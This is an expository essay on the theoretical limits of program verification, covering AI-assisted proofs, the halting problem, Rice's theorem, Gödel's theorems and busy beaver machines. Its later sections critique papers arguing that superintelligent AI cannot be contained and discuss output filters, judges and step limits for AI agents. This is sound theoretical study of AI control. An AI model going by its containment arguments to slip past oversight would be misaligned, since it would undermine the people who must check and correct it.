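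There are fewer figures for the time saved. Lean's developers report that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, about four or five times as long. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, one of which took two days. Microsoft engineers are verifying SymCrypt, the company's core cryptographic library, as they rewrite it in Rust. One of them, Son Ho, said they were verifying code faster than they could write it.

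Models must generate text to produce these proofs, and Lim and colleagues list its cost among the things that must fall before verification can become routine. They also want to reuse proofs when several programs depend on the same library.

### Which programs and which properties

These examples refute claim (c), that no non-trivial program can be proved correct, on most readings of "non-trivial". At Symons and Horner's rate of one branch every ten lines, seL4 has about 870 branches, far more than the ten at which they say the difficulty starts. The programs are also useful and written in general-purpose languages, and some of them can run any program a user supplies. The proof of seL4 establishes how it will respond to any request from user-supplied programs, though not what those programs will do.

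These examples don't show that a "verified" program does everything its users want. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that people mean many different things when they call software formally verified. The most common property in the recent work is that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory. It's popular partly because it is the same for every program, so nobody has to think about what a particular program is for. In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in liblzma, a widely used compression library. Agents have since proved that parts of its decoder use memory safely (*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, 2026), but code can use memory safely and still contain a backdoor.

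Proofs that a program gives the right output are less common, and most cover software for which someone has already defined the right output. Examples are compilers, which have language definitions, and cryptographic code, which has mathematical ones. According to OpenNET, Claude has also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard. In the same project, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of the language. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

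Few proofs cover large programs in which many threads run at once, or every permitted way of using a library. Proofs that a program will respond within a certain time are also uncommon, as are proofs that its running time won't reveal a secret key. For most everyday software, such as a word processor or a hospital's booking system, nobody has written a precise statement of everything the program should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing these statements and choosing the right assumptions have become the main obstacle.

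## The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Each of the 123 libraries needed at least one proof of its own. A tool that could verify any program automatically would make that work unnecessary, but Turing's theorem of 1936 rules out such a tool. The proof of this result, claim (a), takes only a few lines.

### The halting theorem

Suppose someone had written a function called `stops`. It takes the text of any program p and any input x, and it always finishes. It returns "yes" if p would eventually stop on x and "no" if p would run forever. Anyone could then write this program:

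```
contrary(p):
    if stops(p, p) is "yes":
        run forever
    else:
        stop
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program p and uses `stops` to check whether p would halt when given its own text as input. A program can be run on its own text. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

Suppose `contrary` is run on its own text. If `stops` returns "yes", `contrary` runs forever, so the right answer was "no". If `stops` returns "no", `contrary` stops, so the right answer was "yes". Either way `stops` is wrong, so no function can do what `stops` is supposed to do. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each published a proof of this in 1936. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the short version used here.

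A person can sometimes know whether a program halts even when a checker cannot determine it. Suppose a version of `stops` never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering. Any answer it gave about its own `contrary` would be wrong, so it never answers, and `contrary`, which needs that answer, never halts. Anyone who knows that this version of `stops` is never wrong can therefore conclude that `contrary` runs forever on its own text. A programmer could add this case to the checker, but the improved checker would have a new `contrary` of its own.

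### Rice's theorem

People who verify software usually want to know more than whether a program stops. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of the halting problem to semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. "Returns n + 1 for every whole number n" is a semantic property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, and counting the lines is enough to check it. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

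The proof is a reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Suppose a function called `adds_one` could decide, for every program, whether it returns n + 1 for every n. To find out whether some program p stops on some input x, write a new program q:

```
q(n):
    run p on x and ignore the result
    return n + 1
```

If p stops on x, q always reaches its last line, so it is a correct add-one program. If p runs forever on x, q never returns anything. So `adds_one` would return "yes" for q exactly when p stops on x. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

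The same construction works for other properties. The last line of q depends on whether a program that never returns anything has the property. If such a program lacks the property, as in the add-one case, the last line runs some program that has it. If such a program has the property, as with "never returns an odd number", the last line runs a program that lacks it, and the answer is reversed. Putting a crash on the last line shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever crashes.

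### Every program, or this program

Rice's theorem means that no single algorithm is right about every program, but for each program there is some algorithm that is right about it. Any given program either meets a given specification or does not. So of two one-line checkers, one that always prints "correct" and one that always prints "incorrect", one must be right about it, and the difficulty is knowing which. Brain and Polgreen (2024) make the same point in *A Pyramid Of (Formal) Software Verification*, and add that writing the right checker may require verifying the program by hand first.

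Some properties are also easy to check for large classes of programs. A program with no loops or recursion (functions that call themselves) always stops, and a tool can confirm that a program has neither in about the time it takes to read the code.

Some short programs are extremely hard to verify, though. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives an example of about ten lines that takes an even number and looks for two primes that add up to it. If it finds none, it crashes. All its loops count down, so it always stops. But proving that no even number, however large, makes it crash would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which had gone unproved for some 270 years when the essay appeared. The essay raises the worry that ordinary programs might contain equally hard problems without anyone noticing. That is possible, but no such problem turned up in the operating systems, compilers and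 libraries described in the last section.

### What a checker has to give up

An ideal checker would always stop with an answer, approve only correct programs (be sound) and approve every correct program (be complete). A checker that did all three would decide a semantic property for every program, so by Rice's theorem a checker can do at most two. Brain and Polgreen classify verification tools by which of the three they give up. They avoid the words "sound" and "complete", which researchers use in opposite senses, and write about missed bugs and false alarms instead.

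**Type systems** give up completeness. A type system sorts values into kinds, such as numbers and text, and rejects programs that mix them improperly. It would reject this fragment, which adds a number to a piece of text:

```
if n * n < 0:
    return "cat" + 5
```

The square of a whole number is never negative, so the second line never runs and the program is harmless. But the type system does not work out which lines can run. It always stops, and it never accepts a program that would make the kind of mistake it is built to catch, but it rejects some programs that would never make it, and programmers then have to rewrite them. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* points out that this rewriting can be as hard as verification itself, since otherwise anyone could easily verify any program by translating it into a language with a stricter type system.

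**Abstract interpretation** involves the same choice but tracks more information. The tool works out a range that is sure to contain each variable's value, rather than running the program on particular values. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10, and the program sets y to x − x and then divides by y + 5. Since y is always 0, the program always divides by 5. But a tool that tracks only ranges calculates that y lies between −10 and 10, so y + 5 lies between −5 and 15. That range includes 0, so the tool warns of a possible division by zero. A more elaborate tool could also track that both x's are the same number, but this would take more computing. Astrée, the analyzer that Airbus used, is based on abstract interpretation.

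Testing gives up soundness instead. Testers can always stop after a fixed number of tests. Correct programs pass them all, but some faulty programs do too.

**Annotated proofs** are not fully automatic, because a person has to supply the invariants. The checker always stops, never approves a faulty program, and approves any correct program if someone finds a proof. For the 123 libraries, Claude supplied the invariants instead of a person. But Claude is an algorithm, so there must be correct programs for which it will never find a proof, however long it searches.

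Allowing an automatic checker to run forever helps with some specifications but not others. If the specification is "stops when given 7", a checker can run the program on 7 and approve it if it stops. This checker is sound and complete, though it runs forever if the program does. No checker can be both sound and complete for "never crashes", even if it is allowed to run forever. If one existed, we could run it while also testing the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Eventually either the checker would approve the program or a test would crash, so this combined procedure would always stop with the right answer, which Rice's theorem rules out.

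Brain and Polgreen describe each kind of tool as starting with two of the three virtues, with further work bringing it closer to the third. A tool can come very close to having the third for the programs people actually write without having it for every possible program.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2016) applies the halting theorem to AI. Suppose someone has defined harm precisely and written a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether a program R will harm humans when it runs on an input D, which might describe the entire state of the world. The paper constructs a program that runs any Turing machine T on any input I and then carries out a harmful procedure called HarmHumans(). This program harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem.

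"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" proves that no algorithm can detect harm in every program. It applies this result to a superintelligent AI by assuming that the AI could simulate any Turing machine and could run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people. The paper argues that formal verification cannot help, because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, and an AI meant to help with epidemics or poverty would need the state of the world as input.

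Others have drawn sweeping conclusions from this. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is much broader than the text, which reports only that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses the result as one of five arguments that complete control is unattainable, and defines complete control as both fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every scenario. But ensuring that an AI meets safety requirements does not require fully predicting its actions. Wolfram's row of colored cells, for example, looked random but had one property that was certain.

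CSER pointed out that particular programs can be easy to predict. It also rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build an AI that does not. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber can simulate any machine. CSER answered that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they choose which calculations to do for reasons.

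An AI that can simulate every Turing machine may still be possible to contain. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues requires T to be harmless whatever it computes, which they justify by noting that a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. Their proof therefore includes a component that can carry out any computation and that they know to be safe. The danger comes from the call to HarmHumans() after T runs, and a designer could try to keep the simulated programs from reaching anything like it. seL4 is a modest real example, since its proof holds whatever programs its users supply.

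The theorem also depends heavily on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocks every action it cannot prove harmless would meet the first condition but not the second, because it would sometimes block harmless actions. So the theorem rules out a strategy that prevents all harm and never blocks a harmless action, but not one that prevents all harm by being too cautious. Such caution might make the AI useless, which is a serious practical problem but does not prove that the AI will escape.

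Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the Turing machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can solve this for every size, but people can sometimes solve it for a particular size. They reported in 2016 that about 40 machines with five states (roughly, five sets of rules) were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case by finding arguments that fit these particular machines, with a proof checked in Coq.

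CSER's reply also has limits. CSER acknowledges that complex programs may have unintended consequences, and considers this a great potential source of risk. Nobody has written the definition of harm that Alfonseca and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument.

### Computers with finite memory

A Turing machine's tape has no end, but every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so the halting problem is decidable for real computers, at least in principle. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2^n possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. So a program still running after 2^n steps will never stop.

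The proof of the halting theorem fails here because `contrary` needs more than n bits of memory. A checker that uses this method needs n bits to simulate the program and about n more to count up to 2^n. `contrary` contains the checker, so it needs at least that much memory and is not one of the programs the checker has to handle.

This can take too long, because every extra bit doubles the number of states. With 20 bits there are about a million states, which a computer can go through almost instantly. With 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. Brain and Polgreen calculate that a computer with 640 kilobytes of memory, a common amount in the 1980s, has up to 2^5,242,880 states. They suggest treating that number as infinite for practical purposes.

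*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains why working from a program's text, which is much shorter than a list of its states, does not make checking it faster in the worst case. Checking a program with finite memory from its text is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A method that solved one of them in reasonable time would give such a method for every problem in the class, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

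The essay also cites a 2005 result that dividing a program into small components does not, in general, make it feasible to check, and concludes that "Correctness doesn't decompose." This is too strong as a general statement about good engineering, because the result has to cover the worst possible interactions between components, and programmers can avoid many of those. The bakery program, for example, needed only 100 small checks for its 2^100 paths. Going through the states one by one takes 2^n steps, but a proof about a particular program may not need to do that.

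### AI systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can verify every AI system, and propose building systems that are easier to verify. They assume that someone has written a judge, a function that decides whether a system's output is acceptable for a given input. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, a tester can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. This makes the problem decidable, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the testing would take far too long. At 16 bits per word, a 100-word request is 1,600 bits long, so there would be 2^1,600 requests to test.

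They consider a filter more practical. The judge checks each output while the system is in use, and the filter replaces any rejected output with a standard one that the judge accepts, so every output that leaves the system is acceptable to the judge. This short argument covers all 2^1,600 requests, and it works for any network that always stops, even if nobody understands how it reaches its answers.

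Loops make this harder. A language model writes its answer piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cap the length. An AI agent calls a model repeatedly, so the whole run also needs a limit, and Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state. A judge that checks only one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan.

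The published version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but a guarantee that a system always stops is not enough to make its alignment decidable. For any program p, someone could write a system that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and produces an unacceptable output if p has stopped by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This system stops on every input, but all its outputs are acceptable exactly when p never stops, which no algorithm can decide for every p. The problem that Melo and colleagues describe is decidable because the inputs also have a fixed length, which leaves only finitely many to try. They add that a decidable system is not necessarily an aligned one, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

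*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that limiting AI systems to finite machines does not solve the problem either. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations among them, such as five people and a record of who is whose parent.

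The proof is another reduction from halting. For any program p, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of p as a grid. Each row is a moment in time, and each column is a cell of the tape. Each row follows from the one before by p's rules, and p has halted in one of the rows. A finite grid that fits this description exists exactly when p halts. An algorithm that could decide whether the statement's negation is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

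Gumbau Mezquita treats these structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. This does not affect the verification of a single fixed system because, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, exhaustive search can settle the matter for any specific finite structure. Particular proofs can also still cover every size, such as the proof that the summing program is right for every n. Gumbau Mezquita separately argues that a general guarantee is needed because an AI that modifies itself might turn into any of these configurations.

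The other half of the reply to Melo and colleagues is that checking even one finite structure can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many to search. However, PSPACE-hardness describes how the required computation grows across an infinite family of problems, so it cannot show that a particular system is hard to verify against a particular specification. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that it concerns the worst case and does not make every specification intractable.

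### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many verification tools turn a question such as "can this program crash within 50 steps?" into a logical formula, then use a program called a SAT solver to check whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes the formula true. The standard version of this problem is 3-SAT, where the formula is a list of conditions, each with up to three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The choice must satisfy every condition. With n variables, there are 2^n choices to try.

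In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems must also be slow to solve.

AI models refuted ETH in October 2026. An internal Claude model found the core of one refutation on October 16 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and a model at OpenAI found another independently. Both companies produced proofs in Lean. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one. On the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Leaving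 out constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(n × log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list), which is too large for any computer to store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use, which learns a new condition from each dead end. So the refutation does not make today's verification tools faster.

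Now that ETH has been refuted, theorists can no longer use it to argue that a verification problem must take exponential time, although that conclusion may still be true. The PSPACE-completeness result stands because it doesn't depend on ETH. But the refutation makes it easier to see a mistake in Gumbau Mezquita's account of how long checking takes. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, meaning ones whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and infers that some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure. That doesn't follow, because some running times fall between polynomial and exponential, including those of the new algorithms for 3-SAT.

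The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, or whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A practical proof that they are equal would matter far more for verification because, as Fortnow explains, it would let a computer efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a formal proof that isn't too long. Finding a correctness proof might then be nearly as easy as checking one. The halting theorem would still hold, since `contrary` defeats `stops` no matter how fast `stops` runs.

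## Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The halting theorem rules out an algorithm that settles every question about programs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that, for any fixed theory, some correct programs have no proof of correctness in that theory, which is claim (b). By his second theorem, such a theory also cannot prove its own consistency. People often read too much into these results, which Paulson, in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, calls the most misunderstood in mathematics.

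### What the theorems require

The first theorem applies to any theory T that meets three conditions:

- T is consistent, so nobody can derive a contradiction from it.
- An algorithm can list T's axioms.
- T can prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For every such theory T, there is a sentence of arithmetic that T can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's version needed a condition slightly stronger than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.

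The second theorem requires T to include a little more arithmetic, including some induction, the step from n to n + 1 that the proofs about loops also used. Such a T cannot prove the sentence "T is consistent". Palalansoukî (2024) announced a Lean proof of this in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*. To show that T cannot refute its own consistency either, Palalansoukî also assumes that T's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers. Consistency alone is not enough, because a consistent theory can still prove false sentences.

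### From programs to arithmetic

Many claims about programs can be written as sentences of arithmetic. The contents of a program's memory are a string of bits, which is also a number, and each step of the program turns one number into another by a fixed rule. So "program P never does X" becomes "for every whole number n, P has not done X after n steps". For any particular n, calculating the n steps gives a proof in T that P has or has not done X.

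If P does X, for example at step 5,000, a list of the first 5,000 steps proves the sentence is false. So if T can neither prove nor refute a sentence of this kind, the sentence must be true.

bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a program that puts any such theory in this position. It looks for a proof that it will never stop, and stops if it finds one:

```
doubter():
    for each proof in T, shortest first:
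        if it proves "doubter never stops":
            stop
```

Suppose T proves that `doubter` never stops. Then `doubter` eventually finds that proof and stops. But a list of its steps up to that point is a proof in T that it stops, so T contains a contradiction. Therefore, if T is consistent, it has no proof that `doubter` never stops. The search then goes on forever, so "`doubter` never stops" is a true sentence that T cannot prove.

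The second theorem follows from the same argument. If T has enough induction, it can prove everything in the last paragraph, including "if T is consistent, `doubter` never stops". If T could also prove "T is consistent", it could prove that `doubter` never stops, which a consistent T cannot do.

### A program that searches for a contradiction

The standard example uses ZFC, the axioms of set theory that mathematicians usually take as the basis of their subject. A program goes through every possible proof in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

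Researchers have implemented these programs as Turing machines and competed to make them small. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, in May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behavior cannot be settled in ZFC. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. By August 2025 the record was 432 states. Between October 11 and 21, 2026, four new machines reduced it to 215. ChatGPT helped design two of them, and Claude helped write machine-checked proofs for the last three.

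The 215-state machine uses two symbols, so its table has 430 rules. Each rule fits in 10 bits, which makes the program about 540 bytes long.

These machines also limit how much of the busy beaver problem ZFC can solve. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson explains that solving the problem for a given number of states would settle whether every machine of that size stops. ZFC therefore cannot solve it for 215 states or more. The five-state case has been proved, so ZFC first fails at between 6 and 215 states. Aaronson has conjectured that it first fails at 20 or fewer.

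### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, and it has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to a claim that a computer can check one number at a time. Take a whole number n greater than 1, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The claim is that the sum of n's divisors is always less than

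H + e^H × ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the formula gives about 28.32. A program could test every n in turn and stop at the first failure. It would stop only if the Riemann hypothesis were false.

*Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports a machine with 5,372 states that stops exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false, and a later claim of one with 744. The smallest machine whose behavior was then claimed to be independent of ZFC had 748 states. These last two machines were almost the same size. Each searched for something that nobody had ever found, and nobody could prove that either would run forever.

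On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The Riemann machine therefore runs forever. It had seemed as intractable as the ZFC machine, but only because nobody had found the proof yet.

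Failing to verify a program for a long time is weak evidence that it cannot be verified. Showing that a theory cannot prove a sentence requires a separate argument. Such an argument exists for the ZFC machine because its designers based it on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Stronger theories

Gödel's theorems always concern a given theory, and a stronger theory can often prove what a weaker one cannot. In *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10*, SnO2WMaN (2025) announced that a formal logic project had proved ZFC consistent in Lean. Lean can therefore prove that the ZFC machine runs forever.

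Lean can prove that ZFC is consistent because its logic assumes more than ZFC does. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that for a large class of statements, including all those of ordinary arithmetic, Lean proves exactly what ZFC proves with one extra axiom. The extra axiom is that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove that any exist. If one exists, the sets below it form a structure in which all of ZFC's axioms are true, so ZFC must be consistent.

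BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in a theory much stronger than Lean's. If that theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but Lean cannot prove that it does.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows only that it follows from ZFC plus the extra axiom, and ZFC alone might not be enough. The same question arises for the five-state busy beaver proof, since Rocq's logic is also stronger than ZFC's, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, that proof uses no technique that ZFC lacks.

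Any true sentence is provable in some consistent theory, since anyone can add the sentence itself as an axiom. Adding it is justified only if there is a good reason to believe it. In practice, proof is therefore limited to what follows from axioms that people have good reason to accept, and mathematicians can add to those axioms.

### Why useful programs rarely reach the limit

The ZFC machine is shorter than most useful programs, so even a short program can behave in a way that nobody can prove in ZFC. It helps that programmers normally have some idea why their code works. For a loop, the idea might be "the total always matches the items counted so far". Such an idea is often already an invariant, and if it is right, someone can usually turn it into a proof, which seldom needs more than algebra and induction. People also have reasons to believe that the ZFC machine runs forever, but those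 are reasons to believe that ZFC is consistent, and nobody can turn them into a proof in ZFC.

Sometimes a programmer's only reason to believe a program works is that nobody has seen it fail. One example is the program in the last section that crashes if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. But the programmer can often avoid the problem by changing the program. If this program printed "no pair found" instead of crashing, it would be easy to prove that it never crashes, whether or not the conjecture is true.

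However, at least one kind of useful program, the proof checker, already reaches the limit. A proof checker's most important property is that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. Suppose a checker accepts everything that Lean's rules allow. If Lean could prove, without further assumptions, that this checker never accepts a proof of a contradiction, Lean would have proved its own consistency.

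Lean's developers met this problem in 2026, when they added a checker called con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes it as the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. They proved, assuming that the set theory they used is consistent, that everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain structure built from sets. By the second theorem, they needed an assumption of this kind.

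### Where trust in a theory comes from

The second theorem implies that the reasons for trusting a theory must come from outside it. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent theory can prove every sentence, including one that states its own consistency.

Mathematicians have other reasons to believe a theory is consistent. They have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and its axioms look true in their informal picture of sets. They can also show that one theory is consistent if another is. *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts that Mario Carneiro did this for Lean, using ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, which gives someone who trusts set theory but doubts Lean's rules a reason to trust those too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that a verified checker would also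 answer people who worried that Lean's logic itself had a flaw.

A proof that a program P never does X can be trusted if the theory it uses is consistent. If P did X, the theory could also prove that by listing P's steps, and the two proofs would contradict each other. Consistency is not enough for a proof that a program eventually stops. The ZFC machine, for example, searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the added false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". This extended theory proves that the machine stops, although it actually runs forever.

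These doubts apply to all of mathematics, but software is in a better position than most of it. The proof about the summing program needs only algebra and induction on whole numbers. If someone found a contradiction in the theory of enormous infinite sets, the summing program would almost certainly still be correct, and someone could prove that again in a weaker theory.

The second theorem is a bigger obstacle when a program must approve a successor that reasons in the same theory, because of a related result called Löb's theorem.

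### Does arithmetic have too many models to check?

Symons and Horner argue that verifying software would take infinite time even if someone could solve the halting problem. Their argument concerns models of axioms, which are structures in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of arithmetic. Nonstandard models contain these numbers along with extra elements larger than all of them.

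Symons and Horner start from Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about addition and multiplication. By the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, it has infinitely many models that differ in structure. They say that a program satisfies a specification only if every model of the specification corresponds in a certain way to some model of the program. They argue that since nobody can assume anything about the program in advance, each model needs a separate check, and the checking never ends.

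The mistake is in requiring a separate check for each model. Two of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic are:

x + 0 = x

x + next(y) = next(x + y)

Here next(y) is the number after y, so 1 is next(0). By the second axiom, x + 1 equals next(x + 0), which equals next(x) by the first. So x + 1 is the number after x. This two-step proof holds in every model of the axioms, including models nobody has described, because anything that follows from the axioms is true wherever the axioms are true. Logicians call this property soundness.

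A proof about a program likewise derives the program's behavior from its text instead of assuming in advance that the program behaves well. The number of models does not indicate how long such a proof must be, just as the number of paths through the bakery program, 2^100, did not.

A reviewer of the paper raised a similar objection, that all models of Robinson arithmetic satisfy the same sentences, so checking one of them is enough. The premise is false, because Robinson arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, and those are true in some models and false in others. But the objection doesn't depend on this premise, because the models only need to agree on the specification, and a proof of the specification guarantees that. Symons and Horner reply, correctly, that two models can satisfy the same sentences and still have different structures. But a user who wants n + 1 needs the specification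 to be true, and identical structures aren't necessary for that.

Symons and Horner also offer a version of the argument meant to use only standard models. Let G be a sentence that Robinson arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Adding G to the axioms gives a consistent theory, and so does adding "not G". Each theory has a model, and the two models differ. Repeating this with new undecided sentences gives infinitely many models, and they say that all of these models contain only the natural numbers and keep the usual meaning of the symbols.

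Only one model of arithmetic contains exactly the natural numbers, with ordinary addition and multiplication. This is the standard model, and every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false in it, even if no one knows which. Suppose G is "`doubter` never stops", where `doubter` searches for proofs in Robinson arithmetic. G is true of the ordinary numbers, so every model of "not G" is nonstandard. Such a model contains an extra element that acts as the number of the step at which `doubter` stops, although no real run ever reaches that step. If only standard models count, then by Symons and Horner's own criterion there is just one model to check.

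### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply Gödel's idea to AI systems. They consider a system that may either answer a question or say "don't know". The version they published at the FORC conference in 2026, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, uses these definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
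- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer or says "don't know", and its task is to say whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they always stop. The proof uses a close relative of `contrary`:

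```
godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) is "well-behaved":
        run forever
    else:
        stop
```

If A output "well-behaved", the program would run forever and the output would be wrong. So an accurate A never outputs "well-behaved", and the program always stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore conclude that the program is well-behaved, even though A can never output that answer.

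A real system might answer at random or run forever, so the full proof uses a different program. Its input is a program P and a supposed record of A examining P. If the record is valid and ends with A approving P, the program runs P on the same input and returns a different result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, this program always stops, because it only runs programs that A has approved. But if A ever approved this program, someone could give it its own text and the record of that approval. It would then have to return a result different from its own, which is impossible.

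The proof is correct, but its significance depends heavily on the definitions. The person's advantage comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. Without that assumption, the person can prove only that "if A is accurate, this program always stops". A could also print that sentence, and it would be true. If people stopped trusting A, they would no longer have a solution, and this program would no longer count against A having human-level reasoning, even though A had not changed.

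A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also solve the problem, so the advantage is not specific to people. A person can also be in A's position. Suppose Alice is always right, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" If she answers "no", the right answer was yes, and if she answers "yes", the right answer was no, so she has to stay silent. Bob, who trusts her, can correctly say that she will not answer "no", but that doesn't make him a better reasoner than Alice.

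Panigrahy and Sharan make a claim about systems that people assume to be accurate. Their claim is narrower than that of the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds can do something no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and they acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

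The result still holds under a slightly looser definition of accuracy. In one variant, A gives each answer with some probability, which must be within 0.25 of the true probability. If A always finishes, there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 percent but on which A always says "don't know". Another variant sets a time limit. For any number of steps N, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop within N steps, but A cannot report this unless it runs for nearly N steps. A is only slow in this case, because with more time it could run the program and check.

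The 2025 version used "safe" for what the later version calls "accurate", and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for human-level reasoning. Those terms make the theorem sound like a proof that safe AGI is impossible, but a system could do great harm without ever making a false claim, or be harmless despite being wrong about a few contrived programs.

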